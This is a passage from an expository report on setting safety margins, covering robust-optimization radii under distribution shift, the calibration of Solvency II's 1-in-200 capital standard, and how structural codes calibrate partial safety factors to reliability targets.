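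The tuned portfolios still tended to beat those based on the raw data alone and those from another robust method that used a goodness-of-fit test. This is a strong result for an investor who wants good returns and doesn't need a certificate.

*Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment with ten synthetic assets, between 10 and 500 training observations, and radii from 0.0001 to 1. Small to moderate radii performed best, but larger ones were more reliable. Extra data usually improved performance but helped little at large radii, where the worst possible returns determined the portfolio.

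### Comparing tuned and valid radii

Zhang and colleagues measured directly how a tuned radius compares with a reliable one. For sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, they ran 100 trials and recorded:

- the radius that 5-fold cross-validation selected
- the radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 fresh test cases
- the smallest radius whose certificate held in at least 95% of trials.

A real developer can compute only the cross-validated radius, since the other two require a large supply of new cases from the true distribution. All three radii shrank roughly as N^(−1/2), so a hundred times as much data makes each about ten times smaller. The study plots the radii without listing the gaps between them, but the shared rate implies that the gaps shrink by about the same factor. Because the ratio between the valid radius and the tuned one stays about the same, more data would not by itself turn a tuned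 radius into a valid one.

Their results also support tuning the radius. Zhang and colleagues prove that a radius shrinking at almost this rate gives a valid certificate, but the constant in the proof is huge. With 30 inputs and 10,000 observations, their formula gives a radius of more than 20, while the largest radius they tried was 2. So although the theory predicted the rate well, they had to find the size by experiment.

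### Shifts that the validation data do not contain

In all these experiments, the training, validation and test data came from the same distribution. Tuning should work best in that setting, but the main reason for having a safety margin is that the distribution may change, which these experiments did not test.

In the earlier example, the yearly load's mean rises from 100 to 110 and its standard deviation rises from 20 to 25. The type-2 distance between the old and new distributions is about 11.2. The table gives the average yearly cost of capacity and overload combined, assuming the developer has enough data to make sampling error negligible.

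| Type-2 radius | Capacity | Cost in old conditions | Cost in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 151.5 | 158 | 252 |
| 3.2 | 174.4 | 174 | 182 |
| 11.2 | 230.6 | 231 | 231 |

A developer who validates on data from the old conditions would choose a radius of zero. Raising the radius to 3.2 costs about 16 a year in those conditions and saves about 70 a year in the new ones, but the validation data show only the cost. Collecting more data from the old conditions would make the developer more confident in a radius of zero, which is wrong for the new conditions.

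The shrinking radii in the experiments result from this. If cross-validation selects 0.1 with 100 observations and the radius falls as N^(−1/2), it will select about 0.001 with a million. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, argue that if the radius vanishes as data accumulate, robust optimization protects against overfitting but not against substantial shifts. Developers with larger data sets would therefore have less protection against such shifts.

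Li and colleagues derive a bound that includes the shift. It limits the excess loss, meaning how much worse a decision performs in the new conditions than the best possible decision would:

excess loss ≤ L × (distance from the ambiguity set to P_new) + penalty(ε) + terms that do not depend on ε

L limits how steep the loss can be. A larger radius reduces the distance term by bringing the set closer to the new distribution, but it also raises the penalty. To balance the two, a developer needs information about P_new that the training data do not contain, such as the size or direction of the shift.

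The choice of method also depends on what the developer knows about the shift. Li and colleagues compare using a radius with robust satisficing, in which the developer sets an acceptable loss and then limits how fast losses can exceed it as conditions move away from the data. The radius does better if the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can do better if the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. For example, a warehouse manager may expect demand to rise without knowing how far.

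### Validating on shifted data

Supporters of tuning can reasonably reply that the validation data should resemble the conditions the system will face. A driverless-car developer could hold back a whole city or the latest wet season instead of a random fifth of its trips. In the load example, validation on the new conditions would select a radius of 3.2, which costs 49 a year less than the radius of 11.2 that covers the new distribution. The objection to ordinary validation therefore applies to the choice of data rather than to tuning itself.

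Developers should at least keep data that arrive over time in chronological order when splitting them. Guo notes that random splits of financial data let information leak between the training and test periods, which invalidates the stated guarantee. *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios* (2025) sets out a stricter procedure. It tests each candidate radius on a later period, which may come from a different market regime, and gives more weight to observations that should be more common in the target conditions. It then calculates an upper bound on the tail loss that accounts for testing many radii at once, and selects the smallest radius that keeps this bound below a ceiling.

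The weights can leave very little evidence. If w_i is the share of the total weight on observation i, the effective sample size is

n_eff = 1 / Σ w_i²

With 500 equally weighted days, the effective sample size, n_eff, is 500. If ten of those days share all the weight equally, it is 10. The procedure sensibly returns no radius when n_eff falls too low, but this is most likely to happen when the new conditions differ greatly from the old ones. The developer then has to set the margin some other way.

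Sometimes a radius tuned on ordinary data also protects against a shift in the distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization Approaches for a Stochastic Mobile Facility Fleet Sizing*, Shehadeh (2020) planned fleets of vehicles such as mobile clinics from samples of 10 or 50 past demands, choosing the radius by cross-validation. Shehadeh then tested the plans on 10,000 simulated demands from different distributions, including one that widened the range from 20–60 to 10–90. The robust plans cost less than the non-robust ones at every level of shift, both on average and in the worst cases. When demand did not shift, their total cost was slightly higher.

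This protection probably came in part from the small samples. Cross-validation on ten observations has to allow for a lot of sampling error. In one test case with samples of that size, the robust model scheduled nine vehicles and the non-robust model scheduled seven. With 50 observations, both scheduled eight. Shehadeh reports similar cost results for the larger sample, so fleet size is probably not the whole explanation. Even so, a developer with millions of observations can't count on the same side benefit.

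Besides setting the radius, held-out data can correct the forecast at the centre of the set and change the set's shape, as Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) show in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If 30% of held-out outcomes exceed the level that the model expects only 10% to exceed, their method stretches the upper part of every distribution in the set. Their theory gives a radius large enough for the corrected set to contain the true distribution with high probability. In simulations and a study of power outages, the correction produced better decisions than leaving the model unchanged or retraining it. In the outage study, the benefit extended to the most severe events, and the method also produced better decisions than correcting only the centre.

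The load example suggests why this works. A developer who has enough data from the new conditions can move the centre to a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 25, and then a radius of zero gives the best capacity, 174.4. Widening the set around the old centre uses the same information less directly. But the theory of Zhou and colleagues assumes that the held-out cases come from the population the system will face, so their method can correct a shift that has already appeared in the data but isn't guaranteed to correct a later one.

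When the new conditions have not yet occurred, the developer can build a shifted validation set by hand, for example by adding heavier rain to recorded trips. The chosen radius then depends on the size of the shift the developer imagines. In the load example, a shift to a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 25 leads to a radius of 3.2, and a shift twice as large leads to 6.5. The developer still has to judge how far conditions might move, but it is easier to discuss inches of rain with a hydrologist than a Wasserstein distance.

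## Choosing a fixed tail probability: insurance capital

Developers who choose their own radius, by proof or by tuning, also decide how much risk their customers bear. In insurance, regulators make that decision instead of the companies, by setting and publishing one probability of failure that applies to every company. Under Solvency II, that probability is 1 in 200 a year, which corresponds to the 99.5% confidence level.

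A fixed tail probability protects people who can't judge the margin for themselves. The European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007) explains that policyholders pay in advance for a promise the insurer may have to keep much later, and that they know less than the insurer about whether it will be able to. An insurer with a thin margin can charge less, and its customers may not notice the difference until they claim. If every insurer has to meet the same level, none can win business by quietly lowering it. Passengers in driverless taxis are in a similar position, since they can compare fares but not the depth of water that each company's cars will enter.

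A single number is also easy to debate in public. How much to pay for safety is partly a question of values, and ministers and voters who don't know the mathematics can still argue for 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200. Once the level is law, officials can use it to resist lobbying. In 2009, AMICE, a trade body for mutual insurers, complained that proposed parameters for market risk would raise capital requirements substantially, and urged Europe's insurance supervisors to revise them. The supervisors' committee, CEIOPS, replied in its *Summary of Comments on Consultation Paper 70* that its objective was the 99.5% level. To get a lower charge, insurers had to argue that the proposed one was higher than that level required, not just that it was expensive.

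### How the EU arrived at 1 in 200

Before Solvency II, EU insurers calculated their required margin from simple fixed ratios, which did not account for investment risk. In the early 2000s, officials agreed that the new requirement should correspond to a stated probability of ruin over a stated period, but left both values open. A 0.5% probability of ruin over one year entered the plans in July 2005 as a working hypothesis.

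British practice may have influenced the choice. *Difficult Risks and Capital Models* (Frankland, Eshun and colleagues, 2013) mentions that the UK's Individual Capital Assessment, a national regime that came before Solvency II, also used a "1 in 200 year" test. The European Commission started from the premise that no regime can prevent every failure, and justified the number using credit ratings rather than a count of failed insurers. It believed that 99.5% over one year roughly matched a BBB rating, which Standard & Poor's gave to insurers with "good" capital adequacy, meaning that they held 100% to 125% of the capital the agency thought necessary. An A rating would have required 125% to 150%, while a BB rating meant less than 100%.

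The Commission also considered the cost of a stricter level, which would protect policyholders better but make European insurers less competitive abroad. Banks already used 99.9% for credit risk, a level its supporters usually justified by the need for financial stability.

Officials then tested the 0.5% level. In 2006, in the second of a series of trial studies, insurers in 24 countries calculated how much capital they would have to hold. The new requirement was one to three times the old one for life insurers and 2.5 to 4.5 times for other insurers. Much of the increase for other insurers disappeared after officials allowed for the caution built into the old accounting rules. The industry as a whole had enough capital to comply, although some small companies would have had to raise more. The Commission kept the 0.5% level, which it considered a fair balance between protection and competitiveness.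 Affordability probably influenced the decision, since one purpose of comparing the old and new requirements was to see whether the level should be raised or lowered.

The level has since spread beyond Europe. The Insurance Capital Standard, a global standard for large international groups, uses 99.5% VaR to set its stresses for shares (chapter *3.3 Equity risk*).

### VaR or TVaR

The EU also had to choose between VaR, the loss at which the worst years begin, and TVaR, the average loss in those years. The choice was political as well as technical. According to *The pathways to probability*, a trade press report, finance ministry officials debated it with the Commission at a closed meeting in Brussels on 30 November 2006. The chairman of CEIOPS had recently complained about the British Treasury's interventions in the project, saying that "regulators should not be subject to political instructions".

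Many supervisors preferred TVaR, as did reinsurers, which insure other insurers against extreme events. Besides ignoring the size of the worst losses, VaR can give misleading results when an insurer combines risks. Suppose an insurer has two independent risks, each with a 0.4% chance of costing 100 in a year. Each risk alone has a 99.5% VaR of zero, because it causes a loss less often than one year in 200. Together they cause a loss in about 0.8% of years, so their joint VaR is 100. The average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is 80 for each risk and about 100 for the two together. Because 100 is less than the separate total of 160, TVaR correctly shows that pooling the risks doesn't make them worse.

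The European Commission accepted that TVaR was better in theory but chose VaR because most insurers and banks already used it and small companies could calculate it more easily. The Commission also argued that companies lacked the data to estimate TVaR properly, since an event like Hurricane Katrina happens only once in 35 years. Insurers that build their own models may use TVaR if they can show that it gives policyholders equivalent protection.

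The argument about data is weaker than it looks. A company that can't estimate how bad its worst years would be will also struggle to estimate where the worst half per cent of years begins, because both depend on events rarer than any in its records.

Switzerland chose TVaR at 99% for its own regime, the Swiss Solvency Test. How the two standards compare depends on the shape of the tail. For a normal loss, measured in standard deviations above the mean,

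TVaR₀.₉₉ = φ(2.326) / 0.01 = 2.67

where φ is the normal density and 2.326 is the 99% point. The 99.5% VaR is 2.58, so the two standards nearly agree. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a much fatter tail. With t for its 99% point, which is 4.54, and f for its density,

TVaR₀.₉₉ = (f(t) / 0.01) × (3 + t²) / 2 = 7.00

This distribution has a standard deviation of √3, so its TVaR is 4.04 standard deviations above the mean. Its 99.5% point is 5.84, or 3.37 standard deviations. The table applies these results to the yearly load with mean 100 and standard deviation 20.

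| Distribution of the load | Capacity at 99.5% VaR | Capacity at 99% TVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 151.5 | 153.3 |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 167.4 | 180.9 |

The choice of distribution, which isn't determined by either regulator's number, matters more here than the choice of measure. Moving from VaR to TVaR adds 2 to the capacity for the normal load and 13 for the fat-tailed load. Moving from the normal to the fat-tailed load adds 16 under VaR and 28 under TVaR.

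The VaR level that matches a given TVaR level depends on the loss distribution. *The pathways to probability* reports that people often equated 99% TVaR with 99.5% VaR, but that Swiss research suggested 99.6%. The matching VaR level is 99.6% for a normal loss and 99.7% for the Student t loss.

### From a probability to an amount of capital

To convert a probability of 99.5% into an amount of money to hold, an insurer under Solvency II can use the standard formula or build its own model, which its supervisor must approve. Most companies use the formula, according to *Option-Implied Solvency Capital Requirements* (Bauer and Huggenberger, 2022). The formula has two stages.

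In the first, the regulator specifies a stress for each risk, such as a fall in share prices, that should have a 1 in 200 chance of being too mild in any year. The insurer works out how much the stress would reduce its own funds, which are its assets minus its liabilities. That reduction is the capital charge for the risk. If share prices fall by 39% in the stress, an insurer with €100 million in shares has a charge of €39 million, provided its liabilities stay the same.

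In the second, the insurer combines the charges:

SCR = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ )

SCR is the Solvency Capital Requirement, SCRᵢ is the charge for risk i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation the regulator sets for risks i and j. Charges of 30 and 40 combine to 70 if the correlation is 1, about 61 if it is 0.5, and 50 if it is zero. The insurer repeats the calculation at several levels. It combines different kinds of shares into equity risk, then equity risk with risks such as property and interest rates into market risk, and finally market risk with the risks from defaults and from life, health and other insurance.

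The formula is exact when the losses are jointly normal and the charges measure deviations from their expected values. In other cases, as Bauer and Huggenberger note, an insurer can apply a 99.5% stress to every risk and still get a total that does not match the 99.5% level for the whole company. For the two rare risks above, both charges are zero, so the formula gives zero for any correlation, but the true combined VaR is 100.

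Correlations in extreme conditions are very hard to estimate. *Solvency II Calibrations* (Mittnik, 2011) gives an example with 40 years of daily returns, or about 10,000 days. The worst 0.5% of days for each of two assets is 50 days. If the assets' correlation is 0.75, only about 14 of those days will be the same for both. In CEIOPS's *Summary of Comments on Consultation Paper 74*, one industry respondent pointed to the lack of data and warned that raising both the stresses and the correlations after the financial crisis could overstate the total. CEIOPS agreed that correlations should not be based only on crisis experience.

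CEIOPS used judgement to set the correlation between shares listed in developed countries and all "other" equities at 0.75. *Kalibrierung von Marktrisiken in Solvency II* (Mittnik, 2013) lists CEIOPS's own estimates, which ranged from 0.84 for private equity to −0.53 for emerging markets.

### The dispute over the equity stress

In the fifth trial study, shares were the largest part of market risk and made up about a quarter of the total capital requirement, so the stress applied to them had a large effect on how much capital insurers would have to hold.

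CEIOPS (2010) estimated the 1-in-200-year fall in share prices from an index of shares in 23 developed countries, with daily prices from 1973 to 2009. Thirty-six years provide only about 36 separate yearly returns, and a record of that length has about a one in six chance of containing any 1-in-200 year. CEIOPS therefore calculated the return over the year up to each trading day, which produced about 9,000 overlapping yearly returns. The worst half per cent of them were falls of at least 44%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gave 39%, which CEIOPS rejected as too low because real returns have fatter tails.

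Most members of CEIOPS supported a stress of 45%. The figure depended heavily on the choice of index, since the same method gave 39% for the Pacific region, 42% for the Americas and 53% for Europe. A minority preferred 39%. They used European prices from 1998 onwards, took 49% as the largest yearly fall that the rules should cover, and subtracted ten points because the law lets the charge rise or fall by up to ten points with the market. One member state wanted 32%, the figure from the fourth trial study.

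The final rules used a 39% stress, according to Mittnik's 2013 slides. In CEIOPS's data, falls of at least 42% made up 1% of the yearly returns, and falls of at least 33% made up 2.5%. Taken at face value, the adopted stress, before the ten-point adjustment, therefore has a yearly probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 40. The rules also allow a 22% stress for certain strategic and long-term holdings. Milliman (2021), a consultancy, lists no supervisory calibration behind that figure for either category.

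The stress went from 40% in the second trial study to 32% in the fourth, then to 45% in CEIOPS's proposal and finally to 39%, while the 99.5% level stayed the same. In 2007 the European Commission reported that critics of the 40% stress objected to the method, not to the 99.5% target. A public target is hard to bargain down, but insurers and governments can still bargain over the stresses used to apply it.

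### Overlapping years

Mittnik objected to the rolling window itself. Yearly returns ending on consecutive days share more than 99% of their daily data, so 9,000 of them contain little more information about yearly extremes than 36 separate years do. They also rise and fall together in long swings. The ten worst returns in CEIOPS's data all ended between October 2008 and March 2009, so they all come from one crisis.

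To measure the effect, Mittnik simulated two 100-year series of daily returns. Every day's return was an independent draw from the same normal distribution, so the true risk never changed. He then repeatedly estimated the 99.5% VaR from the latest ten years of data. The estimates from daily returns stayed between 2.3% and 2.8%. Those from overlapping yearly returns ranged from 16% to 46% and sometimes changed abruptly after years of stability, so a regulator who relied on them would have raised and lowered capital requirements even though the risk was constant.

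The two series were also independent of each other, yet over shorter periods the correlation between their overlapping yearly returns ranged from −0.65 to 0.75. Mittnik called such parameters spurious because the handling of the data had created them.

His test is probably too harsh on the main equity stress, because CEIOPS used 36 years of data for it instead of ten. It is a fairer test of some of the correlations, which came from only 12 to 15 years of data. Separately, Sun, Nelken and colleagues found in *Error of VAR by overlapping intervals* that overlapping data make VaR estimates too low on average. Insurers that build their own models must also estimate yearly risks from short records, which *Calibration of VaR models with overlapping data* (2019) describes as a significant challenge.

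The closest thing to a supervisory reply to Mittnik's paper predates it. In January 2010, CEIOPS acknowledged that the rolling window could distort the results through autocorrelation (successive returns resembling each other), but said it had to balance this against using as much relevant data as possible. After consulting the industry, it did further statistical work to bring the parameters into line with 99.5% where data were available. Neither statement covers the size of the swings that Mittnik later found.

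Other methods suggest that the original estimate was reasonable, at least for the main group of shares. In 2013, Mittnik fitted a model of changing volatility to non-overlapping weekly returns, simulated 50,000 yearly outcomes and arrived at an estimate of 48%. Bauer and Huggenberger used option prices, which reflect what investors will pay for protection against a fall, and adjusted them for the extra they pay to avoid risk. Their average estimates for 2006 to 2019 were 43% for British shares, 46% for American shares and 48% for the euro area. CEIOPS's 44% is within this range, but the adopted 39% is below it. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because all three methods rely on market behaviour from recent decades, and the option-based estimate for the euro area varied between 38% and 62%.

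The relative charges look worse. Mittnik estimated a stress of 68% for emerging markets and about 50% for private equity and commodities, while the rules applied 49% to all of them. His correlations with developed-country shares were between 0.18 and 0.58, compared with the official 0.75. The least risky mix of these assets had 92% in developed-country shares under the official figures and 34% under his, which put the rest in private equity and commodities. Each mix needed a similar amount of capital under its own set of figures, but the official figures encouraged insurers to put almost everything into one type of asset.

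### Frezal's objection and the yardstick defence

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that better statistics can't solve the problem of estimating a 1-in-200 loss. Even a complete record of the past two centuries would describe a different world, because Europe has acquired cars, electricity, apartment blocks and global trade since the Napoleonic Wars. Many insurers have only about 15 years of usable data. They fit a curve to ordinary years and extend it to the 1-in-200 point, which Frezal thinks can inform them about small fluctuations but not catastrophes.

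He argues that the extension fails because extreme events can have causes that are absent from ordinary years. If share prices fell by 50%, panic might deepen the fall to 80%. Or the authorities might suspend trading and central banks might pump in money, stopping the fall at 50%. These possibilities imply very different tails, and data from calmer years can't show which is right.

The uncertainty is large even if the underlying risk stays the same. If a crash as bad as the one in 2008 happened once in 36 years, and the years are independent, a 95% confidence interval for its yearly probability runs from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. This interval includes the 1-in-200 level, but also levels that would justify far more or far less capital. Frezal asks researchers to state such margins of error openly, and insurers to watch for dangers that their models leave out.

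He also says that nobody could prove a 1-in-200 estimate wrong. That is nearly true for a single company. An insurer with a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year has a 55% chance of surviving for 30 years, compared with 86% at 1 in 200. The difference would be easier to see across 2,000 insurers, where 1 in 200 implies about ten failures a year and 1 in 50 about 40. But seeing few failures wouldn't prove that the stresses were right, since many insurers hold more than the minimum and supervisors step in before a company runs out of money. A crisis could also bring down many companies at once after decades with few failures.

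Defenders of the rule can accept most of this and still use the number as a common standard for comparison rather than a forecast. Two insurers that apply the same stresses can compare their results even if the true probability is 1 in 80. The European Commission came close to this position when it wrote that a clear risk measure would serve as a benchmark for the standard formula and for companies' own models. Structural engineers can likewise use the reliability index β to compare designs.

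How supervisors use the number supports this defence. When an insurer's capital falls below the requirement, supervisors first require it to correct the problem rather than close. They take stronger measures as its capital approaches a lower minimum, at which they can take their most severe action. The requirement therefore works partly as an alarm, which can be useful without an exact probability. EIOPA (2014), the EU authority that replaced CEIOPS, also published the assumptions behind the standard formula, to be read alongside its guidelines on how insurers should assess their own risks. Insurers are supposed to notice if their business doesn't fit these assumptions.

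However, the Solvency II directive presents the number as a forecast, referring to a "probability of at least 99.5%" that an insurer will meet its obligations. Few policyholders would guess that the figure might be only a common standard for comparing insurers.

A yardstick also has to measure different risks on the same scale. If every stress is too mild by a similar proportion, the regulator can correct this by raising the overall level, and comparisons between companies will still be fair. But if some stresses are much milder than others, companies can reduce their required capital without becoming safer by moving towards the risks that the rules understate. Mittnik's portfolios suggest that this was a danger with shares, and the interest-rate stress, which left out negative rates, was uneven too. A regulator of driverless cars who set a demanding test for floods and an easy one for power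 cuts would create the same incentive, and a fleet could pass both tests while still being badly prepared for a power cut.

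## Matching designs that have stood: structural safety factors

Insurance regulators chose a probability of failure first and then argued over which losses corresponded to it. Structural engineers mostly started with buildings that had stood for decades, designed with safety factors that nobody had derived from a probability. They calculated the failure probability those factors implied, then wrote new rules to reproduce it.

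The argument for matching designs that have stood is that better evidence is lacking. The Eurocodes set a target yearly failure probability of about one in a million, which no record of wind or snow could confirm. Engineers also can't build a thousand copies of an office block and load them until they fall. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history of the American load rules by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, explains that the profession relies on calculation more than testing because most of its projects are large and unique. But a country has many structures. If 100,000 similar ones stand for 30 years without a failure, and failures are independent, an engineer can be 95% confident that the yearly failure probability is below one in a million. An insurance supervisor with 36 yearly returns has far too little data to confirm a probability that low.

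Long use also tests things that the calculations leave out. In the main American study, the National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell point out that a building's cladding carries some of the wind load, and that load can move from a weak member to its stronger neighbours. Their calculations didn't include these effects, but the buildings that survived storms had the benefit of them.

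Some errors also cancel out when engineers compare a new design with an old one. In the yearly load example, a capacity of 194 gives β = 4.7 if the load's standard deviation is 20. If the true standard deviation is 30, β is only 3.1. But an engineer who makes the same mistake about a new structure of the same kind, and aims for a β of 4.7, will also choose a capacity of 194. The new structure will be exactly as safe as the old ones, even though nobody knows how safe they are.

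### From one safety factor to several

Until the 1960s, structural codes used a single safety factor. In NIST's example, a designer calculates the stress in a steel beam under its expected load and keeps that stress below 60% of the level at which steel starts to deform permanently, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. Standards writers chose such numbers from experience, and no one knew what risk of failure they implied.

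A single safety factor gives different structures different levels of safety. The National Bureau of Standards team compared two concrete roofs designed for the same snow load, one made of heavy beams and slabs, the other a light folded plate. Engineers can predict a roof's own weight much more accurately than the weight of the snow on it. Most of the load on the heavy roof is its own weight, so with the same safety factor it is less likely to fail than the light one.

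The method can be dangerous when one load offsets another. In one of the team's examples, a wall's own weight presses down with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the wind pulls up on one edge with 500 psi, leaving a net tension of 100 psi. The material can bear 200 psi, so the wall seems to have a safety factor of two. But a wind load only 20% higher would pull with 600 psi and raise the net tension to that limit. Engineers have blamed this effect for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

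Partial factors deal with both problems by giving each source of uncertainty its own number. The American concrete code was already using a version of them in the 1970s:

0.9 × strength ≥ 1.4 × dead load + 1.7 × live load

Dead load is the weight of the building, and live load comes from people, furniture and anything else that moves in and out. Live load has the larger factor because it varies more. The committees still chose these values mostly by judgement.

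Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, compares the two formats on a simple beam with a permanent load along its length and a variable load at its middle. For a span of 6 metres and a target β of 4.2, the beam's average strength must be 2.51 times the average effect of the loads. If a designer uses 2.51 for other spans, Köhler's figures give β = 3.8 at 3 metres and 4.7 at 12 metres, about a sixty-fold difference in failure probability. Longer beams are safer with the same factor because the predictable permanent load makes up more of the total. With partial factors of 1.18 on strength, 1.10 on the permanent load and 1.31 on the variable load, β stays between 4.1 and 4.2 at all three spans.

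### How calibration works

A code committee that wants to replace an old rule without changing the general level of safety can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a range of designs that the code covers, such as steel beams, concrete columns and brick walls, with different proportions of permanent and variable load. Give each design k a weight w_k according to how common it is.
2. Size every design so that it only just passes the old code, then calculate its reliability index β, using the same method and the best available distributions throughout.
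3. Pick a target β_t near the average, or near the values of common designs that engineers consider satisfactory.
4. Find the set of partial factors γ that keeps new designs closest to the target, by minimizing

Σ w_k × (β_k(γ) − β_t)²

where β_k(γ) is the reliability index of design k when the new factors determine its size.

The procedure leaves plenty of room for judgement. The National Bureau of Standards team admitted that their weights were best estimates based on little data, although the results depended more on the range of load proportions than on the weights within it. They also minimized differences in required strength instead of differences in β. Squaring the differences penalizes a design that is too weak no more than one that is too strong by the same amount. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, also tried a formula intended to penalize weak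 designs more heavily.

### The American study of 1980

By the late 1970s, the groups that wrote design rules for steel, concrete and other materials were each moving towards probability-based rules. If each had written its own load factors, an engineer designing a concrete building with a steel roof would have needed two incompatible sets. Ellingwood and three colleagues spent the summer of 1979 developing a common set.

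They first calculated β for existing designs and found large differences. Typical steel beams had a β of about 2.5 under dead and live load, and concrete beams about 2.8. With snow in place of live load, the figures were 2.9 and 3.1. One brick wall had a β of 7.4 with inspected workmanship and 4.7 without inspection, while some metal members in tension had a β of 1.5. As a rough guide, *Load and Resistance Factor Design* equates each extra unit of β with a tenfold reduction in the probability of failure, though the reduction is larger at high values. These values imply that a typical steel beam under dead and live load was about 90 billion times more likely to fail than the inspected brick wall.

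Reliability also depended on the type of load, with β falling to about 2 where wind was the main load. This was partly because the old codes allowed stresses to be a third higher when designers included wind. For a steel beam in an earthquake, β was about 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. The team set separate targets close to the values they had found. The last column of the table converts each target into a probability over the study's 50-year reference period.

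| Loads | Target β | Implied chance of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Dead and live load with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Dead and live load with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

A committee that started from acceptable risk would probably not have made members 30 times more likely to fail in earthquakes than under snow. The team kept the lower β values for wind and earthquakes because structures "do not seem to experience problems" with them. They suggested, without claiming to have shown it, that the simplified wind and earthquake calculations might be cautious in ways that β didn't capture. They left the profession to decide whether to prove that explanation, justify the difference in some other way, reduce the margin for gravity loads or raise the margins for wind and earthquakes.

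The resulting factors were 1.2 for dead load, 1.6 for live load or snow, 1.3 for wind and 1.5 for earthquakes. Habit influenced these too. The calculations supported a factor of about 1.1 for dead load, but the team doubted that engineers would accept such a low number. The American load standard adopted the factors in 1982 and, according to NIST, they had hardly changed by the 1998 edition. Canada, Australia, Japan and the European countries adopted similar rules for combining loads.

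### The Eurocode targets

For ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes recommend β = 3.8 over 50 years or β = 4.7 over one year, with higher values where a failure would do more harm. Both targets are supposed to describe the same structure. If the years are independent, the yearly failure probability of 1.3 in a million at β = 4.7 adds up to about 65 in a million over 50 years, which corresponds to β = 3.8.

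The years aren't independent, because a badly made beam stays badly made. A beam that survives its first year will probably survive a similar second year, so the true risk over 50 years is less than 50 times the first-year risk. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, recommend using only the one-year period.

The studies behind the European target of 3.8 and the American target of 3.0 assumed different distributions for loads and strengths, so the two figures don't show that European floors are nearly twenty times less likely to fail than American ones. Nadolski and colleagues cite the principle, from the international standard on structural reliability, that a target has meaning only together with the models used to calculate it.

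### From β to a partial factor

A target β applies to load and strength together, but one committee usually sets the load factors and others set the factors for concrete, steel or timber. They need a way to divide the margin between them. With a normal load and a normal strength, whose standard deviations are σ_S and σ_R, the strength side's share is

α_R = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

This is called a sensitivity factor. The load side has its own, α_S, with σ_S in the numerator. A material committee can't calculate α_R without knowing the load, so the Eurocodes fix α_R at 0.8 and α_S at 0.7. The true values always satisfy α_R² + α_S² = 1, while the squares of the fixed values add to 1.13. Köhler explains that this small surplus keeps designs at or above the target over a range of splits of the uncertainty between strength and load.

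Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, set out the formula that the new Eurocode for concrete uses for strength:

γ_M = exp(α_R × β × V) / μ

V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the strength divided by its average. The bias μ is the average true strength divided by the strength the design formula gives. If μ is above 1, the formula underestimates the average strength, which already provides some margin, so the factor can be smaller.

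One case is a concrete slab or beam that has no steel reinforcement against shear, the kind of force that makes one part slide past another. The code's figures are α_R = 0.8, β = 3.8, V = 0.137 and μ = 1.085, so

γ_M = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × 0.137) / 1.085 = 1.517 / 1.085 = 1.40

which is the factor in the code. The designer divides the calculated shear strength by 1.4. If V were 0.10, the factor would be 1.25, and if V were 0.18, it would be 1.59.

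Errors in the design formula have a coefficient of variation of 0.107 and account for about 60% of V² in this example. Variation in the concrete matters much less, because shear strength depends only on the cube root of the concrete's strength. Improving the formula would therefore reduce the safety factor more than improving the concrete would.

### What later checks found

Once engineers could calculate β for thousands of designs, they could check whether the Eurocodes met their own targets. Köhler describes an assessment of 540 combinations of material and load. The average β was well below the official yearly target of 4.7, and it varied more between materials than between loads on the same material. The researchers therefore recalibrated the load factors to the existing average, which reflected accepted practice, rather than to the official target.

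*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) similarly checks the revised codes, which Europe planned to publish in full by 2026. The draft gives countries a choice of three rules for combining loads. Across 810 cases, the rules gave average 50-year reliability indices of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, compared with the target of 3.8. Under the first rule, individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. If those values are taken literally, the weakest designs were about 2,400 times more likely to fail than the strongest.

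They then recalibrated the load factors as an example, allowing a separate factor for each variable load.

| Load | Existing factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Imposed (people, furniture, stored goods) | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.35 |

The new factors would reduce the margin on weight, which engineers can predict well, and increase it on snow and wind. Heavy buildings would need less material, and light roofs in snowy places would need more. The standard deviation of β across the designs fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Köhler and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the sharp rise for snow might make a committee hesitate to adopt the new factors.

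Other researchers agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. Nadolski and colleagues report that past standards often left reliability under wind and snow below the Eurocode target, and they recommend different factors for imposed, wind and snow loads. Meinen and Steenbergen want only slightly larger factors for wind and snow, with a smaller one for the weight of materials that vary little.

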